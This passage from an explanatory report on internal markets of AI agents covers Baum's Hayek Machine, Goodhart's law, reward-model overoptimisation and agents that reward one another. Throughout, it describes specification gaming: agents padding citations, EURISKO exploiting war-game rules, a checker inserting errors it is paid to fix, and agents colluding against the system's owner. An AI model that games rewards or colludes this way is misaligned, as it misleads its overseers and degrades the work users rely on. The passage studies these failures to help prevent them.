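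The owner doesn't need to know which agents belong to the group, because the same sum applies to every possible group. Miller and Drexler compare this with a conservation law in physics, which holds wherever one draws a system's boundary. Stopping the ring also depends on charging for computing. If computing were free, C would be zero and the ring could go on forever without growing or shrinking.

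A useless group can also live on S, the payments from outsiders. The idle searcher does this when it sells a bare question to a writer. The sale is consistent with conservation of money because the writer loses exactly what the searcher gains. Miller and Drexler rely on competition to end such arrangements. They expect dishonest sellers in a new market to profit from careless buyers at first, then run out of customers as those buyers lose money to buyers that check what they get. But checking takes a lot of work, and a buyer that deals with a seller only once cannot punish it by going elsewhere. Miller and Drexler present many of these predictions as hypotheses to test.

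### What conservation leaves unprotected

A market version of EURISKO would still need a source of money. Miller and Drexler propose funders outside the system who pay only for end results. The heuristics cannot alter these funders, just as they could not alter Lenat's protected layer. But because the funders don't judge intermediate steps, the heuristics that write and judge other heuristics can still change. These heuristics would earn royalties whenever something they had created proved useful.

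H59 could also collect royalties it did not earn. Suppose a useful heuristic earns 6 in royalties, which its two creators split equally. If H59 adds its name to the list of creators, each of the three gets 2. The total is still 6, so H59 has obeyed the conservation law while taking 1 from each of the real creators. Miller and Drexler's design prevents this by having the creators agree on the split in advance and by stopping any program from interfering with another's property.

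Schmidhuber's 1987 learning programs conserved money but did not strictly enforce individual property rights, as Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber note in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. One agent could therefore steal another's money and use it for a time without benefiting the system as a whole.

In Holland's classifier systems, the agents are rules, and many of them act at the same time. The rules that are active when a reward arrives usually share it, so a rule can profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its activity makes the reward smaller. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, call this a tragedy of the commons, the term for what happens when people overuse a resource that none of them owns.

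Suppose four useful agents share a reward of 10, so each gets 2.5. A fifth agent joins that does nothing useful, and its messages cause enough confusion to cut the expected reward to 9. It still earns 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. The four useful agents lose 0.7 each, or 2.8 in all, of which 1.8 goes to the fifth agent and 1 is lost. More such agents will join because it is profitable. The table assumes that each of them lowers the reward by another 1, and that running costs are 1 for a useful agent and 0.2 for one that does no useful work.

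| Idle agents | Expected reward | Share per agent | Profit of a useful agent | Profit of an idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.50 | 1.50 | – |
| 1 | 9 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.55 |

When the fourth idle agent arrives, the useful agents begin to lose money while the idle ones still make a profit. A system that deletes bankrupt agents will therefore delete the useful ones first. Conservation of money does not prevent this, because the agents receive exactly what the owner pays throughout. The problem arises because nobody owns the right to the reward and can keep the others out.

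### Baum's three conditions

Eric Baum's Hayek Machine adds ownership to conservation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh single out strict property rights as his contribution to this line of work. Baum and Durdanovic state three conditions:

- some agent owns everything
- every transaction between agents is voluntary
- money is conserved in every transaction between agents

The Hayek Machine meets the ownership condition by auctioning the whole task to a single agent. Until the next auction, only that agent can act on the task or collect a reward from it. The sale is voluntary because the current owner can bid too. If the owner bids highest, it keeps the task and pays itself, so it loses no money.

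Under these conditions, Baum and Durdanovic argue, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the whole system receives from the world. To see why, compare the market with and without the newcomer. Let N be the newcomer's profit, O the change in everyone else's combined profit, and W the change in what the world pays, after computing costs. Since money is conserved,

N + O = W

The other agents own everything the newcomer might want to use, so it can affect them only by trading with them. They trade only when they gain from it, so the newcomer cannot profit at their expense. If it makes a profit, it must have raised the world's payments by at least that much.

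Suppose an agent owns a draft answer and expects to collect 9 from it. A newcomer that could improve the draft and collect 9.5 might offer 9.2. The owner would gain 0.2 and the newcomer 0.3, which add up to the extra 0.5 that the improved draft earns from the world. A newcomer that would spoil the draft and collect only 8.5 can't profitably offer more than 8.5, and the owner won't sell for less than 9.

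The argument depends on the agents being rational, meaning they make only profitable trades. Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), a reading group's post on a 1998 paper by Baum, quotes part of the paper's abstract, which allows for agents with limited computing power. The abstract compares Baum's result to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics, which states that an ideal competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. But Baum's agents began as random programs and were far from rational. He conjectured that they would become rational because those that made bad trades would go broke. Until then, a newcomer can make money from other agents' mistakes.

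The argument also assumes that existing agents bid nearly what the work is worth to them, at least when a rival appears. Otherwise a newcomer can profit by making the system worse, because the agent it replaces doesn't trade with it and so has no chance to refuse. Suppose a checker usually buys drafts for 8 and collects 10. A worse checker arrives, bids 9 and collects 9.5. It makes 0.5 and the writer gains 1, but the old checker loses its profit of 2, and the world pays the system 0.5 less than before. If the old checker had been bidding close to 10, the newcomer could not have outbid it and made a profit. But bidders in a first-price auction have reason to bid less than the work is worth to them. In 1996 Baum stated the claim in terms of rivals, saying that a new agent can enter if and only if its expected usefulness is greater than that of its direct competitors.

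Ownership also has to be complete. The Hayek Machine achieves this only by restricting activity to one agent at a time. If several agents worked at once and shared a memory, one could harm the others by cluttering it, without trading with them. Baum and Durdanovic imagine an economy in which agents also buy and sell information, but write that they have not worked out how to build one.

### Stacks of 200 blocks

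Baum and Durdanovic tested these principles mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a pattern that the program cannot touch. The other three contain the same collection of colours between them, randomly arranged. The program moves one block at a time and must copy the pattern onto the second stack, then declare that it is done. It earns a reward of n for correctly copying a pattern of n blocks, and nothing for a wrong copy, running out of moves or partial progress.

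Each agent is a small program that, at every auction, works out what it would do and assigns a value to the result. It bids that value or its whole balance, whichever is smaller, and payments follow the bucket brigade. Agents pay a small tax on the instructions they execute. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a slightly altered copy of itself, gives the copy its starting capital and takes a tenth of the copy's later profits. The system removes an agent when its balance falls below its starting capital, and returns what is left to its creator.

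After about a week of training, the best run solved almost 90 per cent of puzzles with 200-block patterns in three colours. The agents had specialised into a few "cleaners", which removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand "stackers", which tried different ways to add right ones, and "closers", which declared the task done. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a large puzzle, and the only reward came at the end. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried solved patterns of at most eight blocks.

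The 200-block result depended on a function Baum and Durdanovic gave the agents, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy are already right. Most agents bid roughly in proportion to this count. Without the function, the agents evolved an approximation of it and solved patterns of about 50 blocks. In a variant that made mutation easier, they discovered the exact function, but computing it was so slow that after a week they could reliably solve only 20 blocks. Both results are still well above eight. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that an earlier version of the machine could solve Blocks World problems of any size, but only when given intermediate rewards and some simple features.

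Baum and Durdanovic also tried Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out. The machine solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across all their runs, but never more than nine in a single run. They list the winning bids for one solution, which determine the payments, not counting tax and the creators' shares.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
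|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 to the world | 7.369 from A1011 | 0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 to A1052 | 9.208 from A1006 | 1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 to A1011 | 13.741 from A1198 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 to A1006 | 13.000 from the world | −0.741 |

The profits add up to 6.251, which is the reward of 13 minus the 6.749 that the first agent paid in. A1198 also won a fifth auction with a bid of 13.853, which it paid to itself, so it kept the puzzle and finished it. It slightly overvalued the position and lost money this time, but it was making a profit on other puzzles.

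### Breaking the rules on purpose

In some experiments, Baum and Durdanovic broke their own conditions. They gave new agents starting money from outside the economy in some runs, and more than once a bug in the code let agents create money. Each time, the agents quickly learned to exploit the new source of money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. The economy also failed when the tax on computing was much more than a tiny charge per instruction. Money then drained out too fast, and only agents that behaved more or less at random were left.

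A test of property rights changed only how the auction chose its winner. The auction drew a bidder at random, with chances proportional to the bids, rather than always selecting the highest bidder. Some researchers had recommended this method for classifier systems. These runs never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube. With the normal auction and similar help, one run solved 80 per cent of cubes scrambled by 20 quarter-turns.

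Under the random draw, an owner can no longer refuse to sell. If the owner values the task at 9 and a rival bids 3, the rival wins a quarter of the time and pays 3. If the rival can collect 4 from the task, it makes a profit of 1 while the system loses 5. Baum and Durdanovic attribute the collapse to this violation of property rights.

Random choice could also do damage simply by picking agents that make bad moves. A large puzzle takes hundreds of auctions, and a closer that wins too early ends the puzzle with no reward. If each of 100 draws had a 5 per cent chance of picking an agent that ruined the task, the system would finish fewer than 1 per cent of its puzzles, even if every agent's bid were perfect. The six-block result is good evidence against choosing winners at random, but it doesn't separate the loss of property rights from the harm done by bad moves. The money-creation runs don't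 have this problem, since extra money does not by itself make any agent's moves worse. But Baum and Durdanovic describe those failures only briefly and without scores.

The language-model market of Qi and colleagues breaks one of these rules. The steps they list for updating the population do not deduct a new agent's starting balance from its parent, so each newcomer adds money to the market. Because newcomers win their first auction, some of this money passes to whichever agent acted before them. An agent could therefore earn money by repeatedly leaving tasks in a state that attracts newcomers who will fail. The system's reset after a bankruptcy cancels only the payments from the current task. The market still improved with training. It may be less fragile than Baum and Durdanovic's because it started with language models that could already do some of the work, while theirs started with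 random code.

### How well the results hold up

Baum and Durdanovic reported that another version of their machine, Hayek4, could find a set of agents able to solve Blocks World puzzles of any size. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4 and found this result difficult to reproduce. When they installed the five agents of the known solution by hand, the system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles. Progress slowed sharply when they let agents have offspring. They think this was because each new agent was allowed to outbid the others and so interrupted a sequence that already worked. When the system had to find the solution by itself, it usually stopped improving at five blocks.

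Kwee and colleagues did not replicate Baum's system exactly. They used a fixed reward of 100 instead of one that grew with the puzzle, among other changes, and they did not test the version that solved 200 blocks. Still, their system kept Baum's property rights and payment rules and got no further than methods without a market. They wrote that keeping the machine stable "still seems to remain an art". Baum's conditions can stop agents from profiting at the system's expense, but they don't guarantee that useful agents will appear.

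Baum and Durdanovic also tried something close to the market-based EURISKO that Miller and Drexler had proposed. They added agents that never bid and only wrote or modified other agents, in return for a share of the profits of whatever they created. A creator whose creations lost money overall was removed along with them. These creators did the job of EURISKO's rule-writing heuristics, but they could not gain by claiming credit for other agents' successes. After a week, the system did 30 to 50 per cent better than a control in which random mutations replaced the creators' work. But the creators took so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simpler one without them. Baum and Durdanovic concluded that the method was probably not practical with the techniques they had.

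### What the owner still has to get right

Agents can still earn money without doing useful work when all three conditions hold. Miller and Drexler list fraud and monopoly among the problems that simple rules of ownership cannot remove. Software can block every theft, because a transfer without the owner's consent is easy to recognise. To block every fraud, it would have to interpret any promise that one program might make to another and check whether the promise was kept. Miller and Drexler suggest building markets without special protection against such problems and observing what happens.

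The conditions also don't guarantee that the outside reward is for work the owner wants. Baum's argument shows only that agents must get more money from the world to prosper. Miller and Drexler similarly note that the system will select heuristics that are good at meeting the funders' criteria, whatever those are.

EURISKO's most famous success is an example. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a naval war game tournament, and it won. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit had no effect. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and EURISKO found new loopholes. The program did what Lenat wanted, which was to win the tournament, but he acknowledged that little of what it found was likely to apply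 to real ships. A navy that paid for tournament victories would have bought these designs, and the payments could have met all three of Baum's conditions.

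## How prices, wealth and rewards become proxies that agents over-optimise

A market that conserves money and enforces property rights can still reward the wrong thing. In the question-answering system, the owner wants to help the people who ask the questions, and uses three numbers as proxies for that aim. The outside reward stands for the benefit to the user, the checker's bid for the quality of a draft, and an agent's balance for its competence when the system decides which agents to copy or delete. Checkers base their bids on the reward they expect, and balances build up from the bids, so a fault in the reward spreads to both.

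### How an error travels down the chain

The owner in the earlier example pays 10 for any answer with at least three citations. A careful writer cites only pages that support its claims, and reaches three citations 60 per cent of the time. A writer that pads its drafts with irrelevant citations always reaches three. A checker can therefore expect to earn 6 from a careful draft and 10 from a padded one. If it keeps a margin of 1, it bids 5 for the careful draft and 9 for the padded one.

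Writers can respond to the owner's rule without access to it, because they can observe that padded drafts sell for 4 more. The change also affects which documents they buy. A single page that settles the question gives a writer one honest citation, while ten loosely related pages give it all the citations it needs. If writers also keep a margin of 1, they pay 4 for the single page and 8 for the ten. Searchers that collect pages in bulk can then outbid careful searchers for the right to start, and the careful ones go bankrupt if the owner charges rent.

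All the accounts balance, every sale is voluntary, and the prices forecast the reward well. More accurate prices would make things worse because they would pass the owner's mistake to the searchers with less distortion.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other or optimising for unintended goals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives two reasons why goals within a system can depart from the goal of the whole. Breaking a goal into pieces can distort it, because the pieces may not add up to the original. The agents that receive the pieces may also have goals of their own, such as self-preservation or influence, much as a company's departments can gain power and harm the rest of the company.

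The searcher's new target of ten pages is a distorted part of the owner's goal. Selection by wealth can also produce something like self-preservation, because only agents that keep their balances above zero remain. The paper's examples come mostly from organisations and biology, so they make such conflicts plausible in AI systems but don't show how common they would be.

### Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

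Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. All four can occur in an internal market.

| Variant | Why the measure stops working | Case in an internal market |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains random error, so choosing the highest value also selects for error | The winning bidder is often the one that overestimated the job most |
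| Extremal | Extreme values occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | Answers with three citations are better than answers with one, but answers with forty are mostly padding |
| Causal | An intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal | The owner gives extra money to promising agents, and a high balance stops being a sign of skill |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | A checker that earns 1 for each error it corrects puts in errors of its own |

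Extremal failures include what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was built for and read too low above it. Fixed bids, like those in the market of Qi and colleagues, could fail similarly. Training on the MATH problems ran from the easiest level to the hardest, so a bid that suited an agent on easy problems may be too high on hard ones. During training, the agent would lose money on the hard problems and might go bankrupt. Testing has no payments, so nothing would correct a bid that no longer suits the problems.

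The checker in the table is an example of a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term for cases where the regulator's incentive gives the agent a reason to manipulate the measure. They distinguish it from Campbell's law, under which agents already have their own goals and exploit a measure they know the regulator will use. An internal market works by rewarding agents, so it is especially open to cobra effects.

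### Why the highest bid is usually too high

Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact. Auctions are particularly prone to it because the highest bid always wins.

Suppose ten writers each estimate what a set of documents is worth and bid that amount. Their estimates are right on average, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The highest of the ten bids will still exceed the true value by about 1.54s on average, and the highest of 100 by about 2.5s. Economists call this the winner's curse. If the documents are worth 6.4 and s is 0.5, the winning bid averages about 7.17 with ten writers and 7.65 with 100.

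A second-price auction only partly solves the problem. With ten bidders, the second-highest bid is still about 1.0s too high on average. With three bidders it is right on average, and with two it is about 0.56s too low. Adding rivals to stop prices from collapsing can therefore push them above the true value. If the agents all run on the same language model, their errors will probably be similar, so the highest bid will stand out less, but comparing the bids would not reveal an error they all share.

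Overestimates can also add up along a chain. Suppose a draft is worth 9 and ten checkers bid for it with s at 0.5. It then sells for 9.77 on average. If writers always turn the documents into a usable draft, the documents are worth 9.77 in money to each writer. Ten writers bidding with the same error push the price of the documents to 10.54, and ten searchers push the price of the bare question to 11.31. The owner pays only 9 on average, so the agents together lose 2.31 per question to the house. Margins have the opposite effect, because they lower the prices of early steps.

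When agents differ in ability, a high bid is partly a sign of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score to believe when true value and error are independent and both follow bell curves. If the errors average zero, it comes to:

expected value = average + (score − average) × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)]

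Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1 for true values and 0.5 for errors, the fraction is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. A bid 2 above the average then indicates a job worth 1.6 above the average. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2, the same bid indicates a job worth only 0.4 above the average. In both cases the highest bidder is still the best choice, but its bid is a poor guide to what the work is worth.

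*Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, says that regressional failure seems the easiest kind to overcome, since an agent can use Bayes's rule to work out how much to discount its estimate. A bidder can do this only if it knows how large its errors tend to be, and the *MarketBench* results give reason to doubt that language models know this.

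### Can losses correct the bids?

Overbidders lose money, so they should eventually be driven out of the market or learn to bid less. In the example of ten writers, the winner loses about 0.77 each time. A writer that starts with 20 can afford about 26 such wins, and since it wins one auction in ten, it would last about 260 auctions. New overbidders may also keep arriving if newcomers always start with the highest bid, as they do in the market of Qi and colleagues.

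Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, prove that a correction of this kind works in the long run. They study a single agent that has limited computing power and faces one decision after another. The agent makes each decision by holding an auction among hypotheses, small programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that pays 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time, until it can no longer afford to bid so much.

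The system also gives each hypothesis a small allowance, so that any that run out of money can eventually bid again. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. The allowances break conservation of money, but only by a controlled amount. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the total by which winning bids exceed rewards can't be larger than the total allowance. Under this schedule, the average overestimate is at most about 0.085 per decision after 100 decisions and 0.012 after 1,000.

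The allowance also ensures that the agent keeps testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get. From this, Oesterheld and colleagues derive a guarantee about rewards. If the agent can efficiently identify an option whose reward is at least a known amount L, then its average reward will be at least L in the long run. This is because a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L always delivers at least that much. It never loses money by winning, so the agent can't go on expecting less than L. For example, if one option gives a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and the reward from another is a distant binary digit of π that the agent can't predict, the agent learns to take the 0.6.

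The guarantee applies to long-run averages, so it allows serious mistakes along the way. It also assumes that agents consider only the current round's reward when making each decision. The theorem does not cover chains of agents in which a searcher's income depends on what later agents will pay.

Even where the theorem applies, it won't help an owner who rewards the wrong thing, because the reward in the proof is whatever the environment gives. Suppose the owner gives a reward of 1 for any answer with three citations. A hypothesis that recommends padding answers with citations and promises a reward of 1 will always be correct. The proof that overbidding disappears also shows that the agent must earn an average of 1 in the long run. It can't do that by writing careful drafts that qualify only 60 per cent of the time, so it will learn to pad.

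### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

An owner who knows that the citation count leaves things out may do better to offer no incentive than to pay for citations. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when this is the case. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills.

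In the model, an agent divides its effort between a task that the owner can measure and one that the owner cannot. The best rate of pay for measured performance is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / [1 + r · σ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)]

- B₁ and B₂ are what an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the owner.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly to the agent.
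- C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other.
- r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the random error in the measure.

The best rate falls if the two tasks compete for the same effort (C₁₂ is positive) and rises if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). The denominator lowers the rate when the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk.

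Suppose a writer is measured on adding citations but not on checking that the sources support the text. Let C₁₁ and C₂₂ be 1 and C₁₂ be 0.5, with no error in the measure. An extra unit of effort is worth 2 to the owner if spent adding citations and 6 if spent checking sources. Without a bonus, the writer willingly puts 4 units of effort into each task.

| Bonus per unit of citation work | Effort on adding citations | Effort on checking sources | Value to the owner, before pay |
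|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 24 |

The citation work triples while the value of the answers falls by a quarter. The formula gives a best rate of 2 − 6 × 0.5 = −1, so the owner should charge the writer for citations. But the writer can easily avoid the charge by leaving citations out. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when an agent can freely lower its measured performance, it may be best to offer no incentive, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

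They prove a stronger result for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part. For these jobs, a fixed wage is best even if the agent doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would draw all its effort to the measured part. The proof assumes that the agent will do some work without a bonus and will divide that work as the owner asks.

The assumption seems reasonable for a language model that follows instructions, but less so for Baum's randomly generated agents. In any market that selects by wealth, an agent that spends effort on unpaid checking will tend to end up with less wealth than one that doesn't. Tasks can also compete directly for an agent's effort. On the MATH problems, Qi and colleagues limited each agent to an average of about 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of output, so an agent must do less of one task to do more of another.

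Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another where possible. In the question-answering system, one agent could earn a bonus for finding citations while another checked them for a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research on electronics companies, which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own salespeople instead of using independent representatives. This fits the theory that strong incentives suit work that is easy to measure.

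### How far an agent can push a reward before it fails

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a language model optimises an imperfect reward. The reward came from a reward model, a program that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, then optimised answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

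They tried two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

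Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings. Early stopping is harder to arrange in a market that keeps replacing its agents, because the selection has no natural end.

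Random errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall in the gold score. With such errors, a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold score, although the gold score rises by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a proxy depends heavily on how its errors are distributed, especially on how common very large errors are. Long-tailed errors make harm to the true goal more likely. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful.

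For instance, one draft in a thousand might contain a phrase that makes a scoring program award full marks whatever the content. The chance that at least one draft has the phrase is about 1 per cent among ten drafts, 63 per cent among 1,000 and over 99 per cent among 5,000. With 5,000 drafts, a system that always picks the top score will therefore almost always pick one with the phrase. If such drafts are of average quality, the result is no better than picking a draft at random, and if they are below average, it is worse.

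The experiments used GPT-3 models and a program in place of human judges, and they involved no trading. They are good evidence that a reward can rise while quality falls, but an owner can't use them to find where quality would peak in a market. Qi and colleagues' reward changes on the MATH problems don't help with this either, since accuracy fell whether rewards went up or down.

### Several agents acting on one measure

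A proxy can also fail when no single agent pushes it far. Manheim (2018) calls this accidental steering, one of five kinds of failure between agents described in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose answers improve with each citation up to ten and become unreadable beyond that. If a searcher, a writer and a checker each add four citations, each stays well below ten, but the answer ends up with twelve. Manheim cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

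Agents with compatible goals can also waste money competing for a resource, which Manheim classes as a coordination failure. Suppose two agents have 10 units of money each and divide a fixed amount of computer memory in proportion to their bids. Each gets half the memory whether both bid 1 or both bid 5, but the higher bids leave each with 5 for its work instead of 9. In an internal market the money goes to another agent or to the house, so the owner has not necessarily lost it, but the bidding does harm when it leaves the agents unable to pay for the computing their work requires.

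In the other three failures, one agent takes advantage of another. In adversarial optimisation, an agent exploits gaps in another's model of the world, as when a writer learns which kinds of bad draft a checker overvalues. In input spoofing and filtering, an agent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence. A searcher might leave out a document that contradicts the others, because a question with no apparent conflict sells for more. In goal co-option, an agent takes control of something the victim depends on, such as its reward or output. An owner can prevent much of this by not letting agents edit one another's balances or instructions, but access controls won't stop a searcher from leaving out documents.

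Manheim adds that payments between agents can create or magnify any of these failures. He illustrates the failures with simplified models and examples from finance, fishing and academic research, so his list is more useful for finding weak points in a market than for estimating how often failures will occur.

Agents may also pass on methods of gaming a measure. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes this risk in systems that settle questions by majority vote. One agent produces an answer designed to win the vote, and the next receives the winning answer as context and picks up the same strategy. Similarly, if a system acts automatically on answers given with high confidence, agents could learn from one another to sound confident. In a market that copies its richest agents, padding could spread even without such learning, because copies of a writer that got rich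 by padding would inherit its instructions.

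## How agents that reward or grade each other inflate the score

An owner who has watched writers pad their drafts might stop counting citations and have another agent decide what each draft is worth. The writer's reward then comes from an agent that may itself be learning, or may have something to gain. How easily that agent can inflate the reward depends on who pays for it. The agent may have to pay out of its own earnings, spend the owner's money, or just write down a number that the training process treats as a reward.

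### Agents that give away their own reward

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let learning agents reward one another in a simulated orchard called Harvest. Ten agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. An agent can fire a beam that removes other agents for 25 steps, or give a reward of 1, which the agents within range share. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for where the reward for a gift comes from.

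| Rule | Source of the gift | Effect on the total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The giver loses 1 | None |
| Fixed budget | Each agent gets 40 per episode, which it can only give away | Adds up to 400 per episode |
| Replenishable budget | Each agent can give away 1 for every 2 apples it collects | Adds up to half the value of the apples |

Lupu and Precup count gifts as well as apples in their measure of average return, so agents under either budget rule could raise it without collecting more apples. They warn that a large budget could draw agents away from the task. In their runs, however, agents with budgets did about as badly as agents that could not give, and both overharvested between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Only the zero-sum agents avoided this, and they reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

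Generosity explains only part of this result. Agents act mostly at random early in training, so the zero-sum agents gave gifts by accident and lost 1 point of reward each time another agent was in range to receive one. Lupu and Precup think this taught them to remove the agents in front of them, which later kept the number of harvesters down. With both gifts and the beam switched off, the zero-sum agents still became greedy more slowly than the others, which suggests that gifts had also encouraged some restraint.

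Under every rule, the agents eventually made almost no gifts, because each did better by accepting gifts without giving any. They did not form the mutual-reward rings that Miller and Drexler worried about, even when giving did not reduce their own reward. One likely reason is that the agents could not tell one another apart, so none of them could return a favour. Lupu and Precup suggest making cheats identifiable so that agents can learn to cooperate with those that reciprocate, but this would also make it possible for agents to form a ring.

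Some later work kept the rule that a gift is subtracted from the giver's own reward. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward among the group in fractions that add up to 1. An agent that earns 10 and assigns 0.2 to a partner keeps 8 and gives 2, so the group's total stays the same. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) found that gifts made selfish agents more likely to settle on the best outcome for the group in risky coordination games.

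### Agents that learn what to pay for

An agent that simply has "give a reward" among its possible actions finds it hard to learn when to use it. The cost is immediate, but the benefit comes only after the recipient has changed its behaviour, which can take many episodes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore gave each agent a separate incentive function. This is a neural network that observes what the other agents do and sets a reward for each of them, up to a fixed limit. Training repeats four steps:

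1. The agents play an episode, and the incentive functions hand out rewards.
2. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more from the task and from the other agents' rewards combined.
3. The agents play again with their new behaviour.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own task reward in the second episode, minus α times the rewards it gave in the first.

The number α sets the weight of the penalty for giving. This penalty affects only the incentive function and does not reduce the reward that shapes the giver's own behaviour, so the incentives add to the system's total reward, much as a gift budget does.

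In one test game, a player must give up 1 point to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and collect 10. Ordinary learners failed because neither would give up the point. With incentive functions, which let agents reward each other, pairs came close to the best possible total of 9. In a second game, Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. One agent learned to clean while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as much as a centrally trained system.

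But the paying agent became a worse judge of cleaning as training went on. Yang and colleagues tested it with scripted partners during training. Up to episode 35,000, it paid much more for clearing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was paying for misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that its real partner had by then become so reliable that the incentive function "forgot" the difference. A cleaner could then have earned rewards without clearing any waste, although no cleaner had tried to deceive the payer.

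Each agent uses its incentive function for its own benefit. Yang and colleagues also paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Their agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then betrayed it. The pair's total was about −3, compared with about −2 when two agents with incentive functions played each other and both cooperated. They leave open how to prevent this kind of exploitation.

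Agents in an internal market could profit at the owner's expense. A checker that earns 1 for each error it corrects could learn to pay the writer 0.4 for each error in a draft. For each error, the writer would gain 0.4 and the checker 0.6, even though neither had proposed a deal. Yang and colleagues did not test such a case, but their method would allow it.

### A judge with the owner's money

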